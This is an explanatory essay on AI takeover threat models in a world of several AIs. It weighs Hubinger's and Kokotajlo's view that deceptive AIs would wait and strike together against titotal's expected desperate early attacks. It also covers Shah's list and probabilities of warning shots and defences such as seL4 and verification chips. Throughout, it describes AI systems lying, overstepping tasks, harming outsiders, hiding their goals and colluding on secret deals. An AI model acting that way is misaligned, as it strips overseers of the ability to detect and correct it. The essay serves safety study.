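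A world with one dominant AI has dangers even if the AI is obedient. In *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, Duettmann (2025) warns that a single organisation controlling advanced AI could permanently impose its values on everyone, and that the struggle to lead it would favour ruthless people. Attackers would have one target, and one mistake could affect everything. The organisation would also test its AI less thoroughly than many independent groups could, so the AI might deceive it more easily. Duettmann, who works at the Foresight Institute, accepts that a world of many AIs would also be dangerous, because more people could make biological weapons or launch cyberattacks and any AI might attempt a takeover. She argues only that such a world may be the lesser evil and deserves more study.

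Many of her points concern the people who control an AI. These points matter most if alignment succeeds and the remaining danger is the abuse of power. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's argument applies best when alignment usually fails. Neither argument helps much with the case in between, where most AIs are aligned but a single exception could be disastrous.

### Would failed attempts warn people?

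People can correct their mistakes only if the early ones are visible and survivable. titotal expects many such mistakes. If rivals arrive faster than AIs gain strength, many AIs will attack early and fail. titotal imagines daily news of software that tried to gas its developers or begged to be let out of its box. He thinks it extremely unlikely that life would look normal during a slow takeover.

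Hubinger expects no such warning if the AIs are alike. Deceptive AIs with similar goals could all wait for the best moment and then act together, leaving people no chance to recover. Kokotajlo compares them to sailors planning a mutiny, who keep quiet until they are strong enough to win, so the captain may notice nothing even as discontent gradually grows. Kokotajlo adds that if AIs can deceive people and judge whether a takeover would work before they are able to carry one out, their first attempt should succeed.

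Shah answered Hubinger with five ways in which a warning could still come:

1. An AI too incompetent to count as either aligned or misaligned does something bad, which makes it clear that stronger AIs built the same way would deceive people.
2. A misaligned AI carries out a deceptive plan badly, and people catch it.
3. A misaligned AI is about to be replaced and tries a plan that it knows will probably fail.
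4. A person demonstrates convincingly that an AI is misaligned.
5. Another AI demonstrates it.

Shah agreed that the last is less likely if AIs are alike, but thought similarity made little difference to the others unless abilities jumped suddenly. Besides his point about like-minded successors, Hubinger replied that AIs acting together would be less likely to bungle a plan. He didn't count the first and fourth as warnings of deception, because he reserved the term for obvious real-world harm from a model in use. He compared finding deception in a laboratory to studying reactor meltdowns, and a warning to the Chernobyl disaster itself. Shah was willing to count laboratory evidence if it could convince experts.

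Shah also estimated how likely various warnings were, assuming that AI abilities grew gradually and that people hadn't solved the problem by the time AIs could do each kind of damage.

| Warning | Shah's estimate |
|---|---|
| Minor damage, such as an assistant lying about which software it can use | 95% |
| Harm comparable to a crime, such as an AI embezzling from the company it runs | 90% |
| Major damage, such as an AI secretly blowing up an enemy's building | 60% |
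| A failed attempt to take over the world | 20% |

The last figure leaves out attempts that other AIs defeat. Shah thinks people would already have lost meaningful control by the time that happened, so the warning would not help them. Some of the failures titotal expects, in which rival AIs defeat the leader, would therefore come too late by Shah's standard.

The incidents made public by December 2026, such as those in the AI Security Institute's hacking test and at Hugging Face, show that AI agents can harm outsiders long before they can take over. These incidents count as warnings under Shah's broad definition, but they don't help much in deciding between titotal's view and Hubinger's.

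titotal predicts desperate attacks by AIs that have lasting goals and fear their rivals. The agents in these incidents seem to have been pursuing an assigned task or another short-term aim, and there is no sign that any of them was trying to strike before a rival could. Hubinger predicts that AIs with lasting goals will stay hidden, and an agent that oversteps during a task tells us almost nothing about whether others are hiding. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that some current models are secretly waiting for an opportunity, and expects incidents like these with 95% probability if they are and 90% if they aren't. Seeing the incidents should raise the 20% only to about 21%.

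The lack of any known takeover attempt is also ambiguous, because AIs may be waiting or may not want to take over. An AI that accepted a high risk of discovery to stop a successor with different goals would be better evidence for titotal's view, and records of copies agreeing to wait would be better evidence for Hubinger's.

### What could make a world of several AIs safer?

Better defences would help protect people from both lone AIs and rival ones. *You don't understand the offense-defense balance* gives examples. It is hard to regulate every machine that can make DNA, but a pandemic is much harder to start if everyone has ready access to vaccines and treatments. Governments can also give security professionals the best AI tools instead of trying to stop all AI cyberattacks through regulation. The cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin has promoted this approach as "defensive acceleration".

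Duettmann recommends building computer systems that remain secure when one part fails. Her example is seL4, a small operating-system core that gives each component access only to what it needs. Mathematical proofs show that it keeps the components apart, so an attacker who breaks into one can't easily reach the others. It withstood attacks in a challenge run by DARPA, the American military research agency. She also proposes that US intelligence agencies tell companies about the software flaws they have found, and give them time to fix the flaws before making them public.

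Stronger defences have limits. One threat that Otto and SammyDMartin describe begins inside the developer's laboratory, so defences elsewhere may help too late. Millidge points out that many defences against attacks by a misaligned AI would also stop an aligned AI from disabling its misaligned rivals. These defences make a takeover by anyone less likely, but that is good for people only if they can live safely among the AIs that remain.

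Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also want AIs to face worse consequences when their attacks fail. This deters only an AI that has something left to lose. titotal's kamikaze AI expects destruction if it waits, so the threat of destruction gives it no reason to hold back. Severe punishment could also discourage a misaligned AI from confessing, which would undermine Redwood Research's proposal to reward AIs that reveal themselves. And if only other AIs are strong enough to punish an attacker, people have to depend on those AIs to do it.

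Greater variety among AIs would make it less likely that they all share a fault or a plan. But one reader of Hubinger's argument noted that similar AIs may find it easier to check each other's claims and are more likely to agree about what counts as fair. Variety could replace some of the risk of a joint takeover with a risk of failed bargains and war. Adding developers could increase variety, but Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that having more projects also makes it harder for people to agree not to build power-seeking AI at all, and to find and disable any that exists. They doubt that adding projects would make people safer overall.

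They are more confident about repairing software flaws early, limiting AIs' resources and designing AIs that want less, because these steps would also make a lone AI less dangerous. However, an AI designed to want less may lose ground to one that wants everything.

People could also prepare ways to check that rivals are keeping an agreement. In AI Futures Project's scenario, the treaty at first requires countries to shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power, because nobody has yet made enough chips that can enforce it more precisely. The economy suffers badly for months. Countries can then lift some restrictions by using devices that let inspectors confirm what a server is doing, but only because people had worked on these devices in advance. The new chips run Consensus-1, which also enforces the AIs' secret deal, so people would need to be able to inspect Consensus-1 too.
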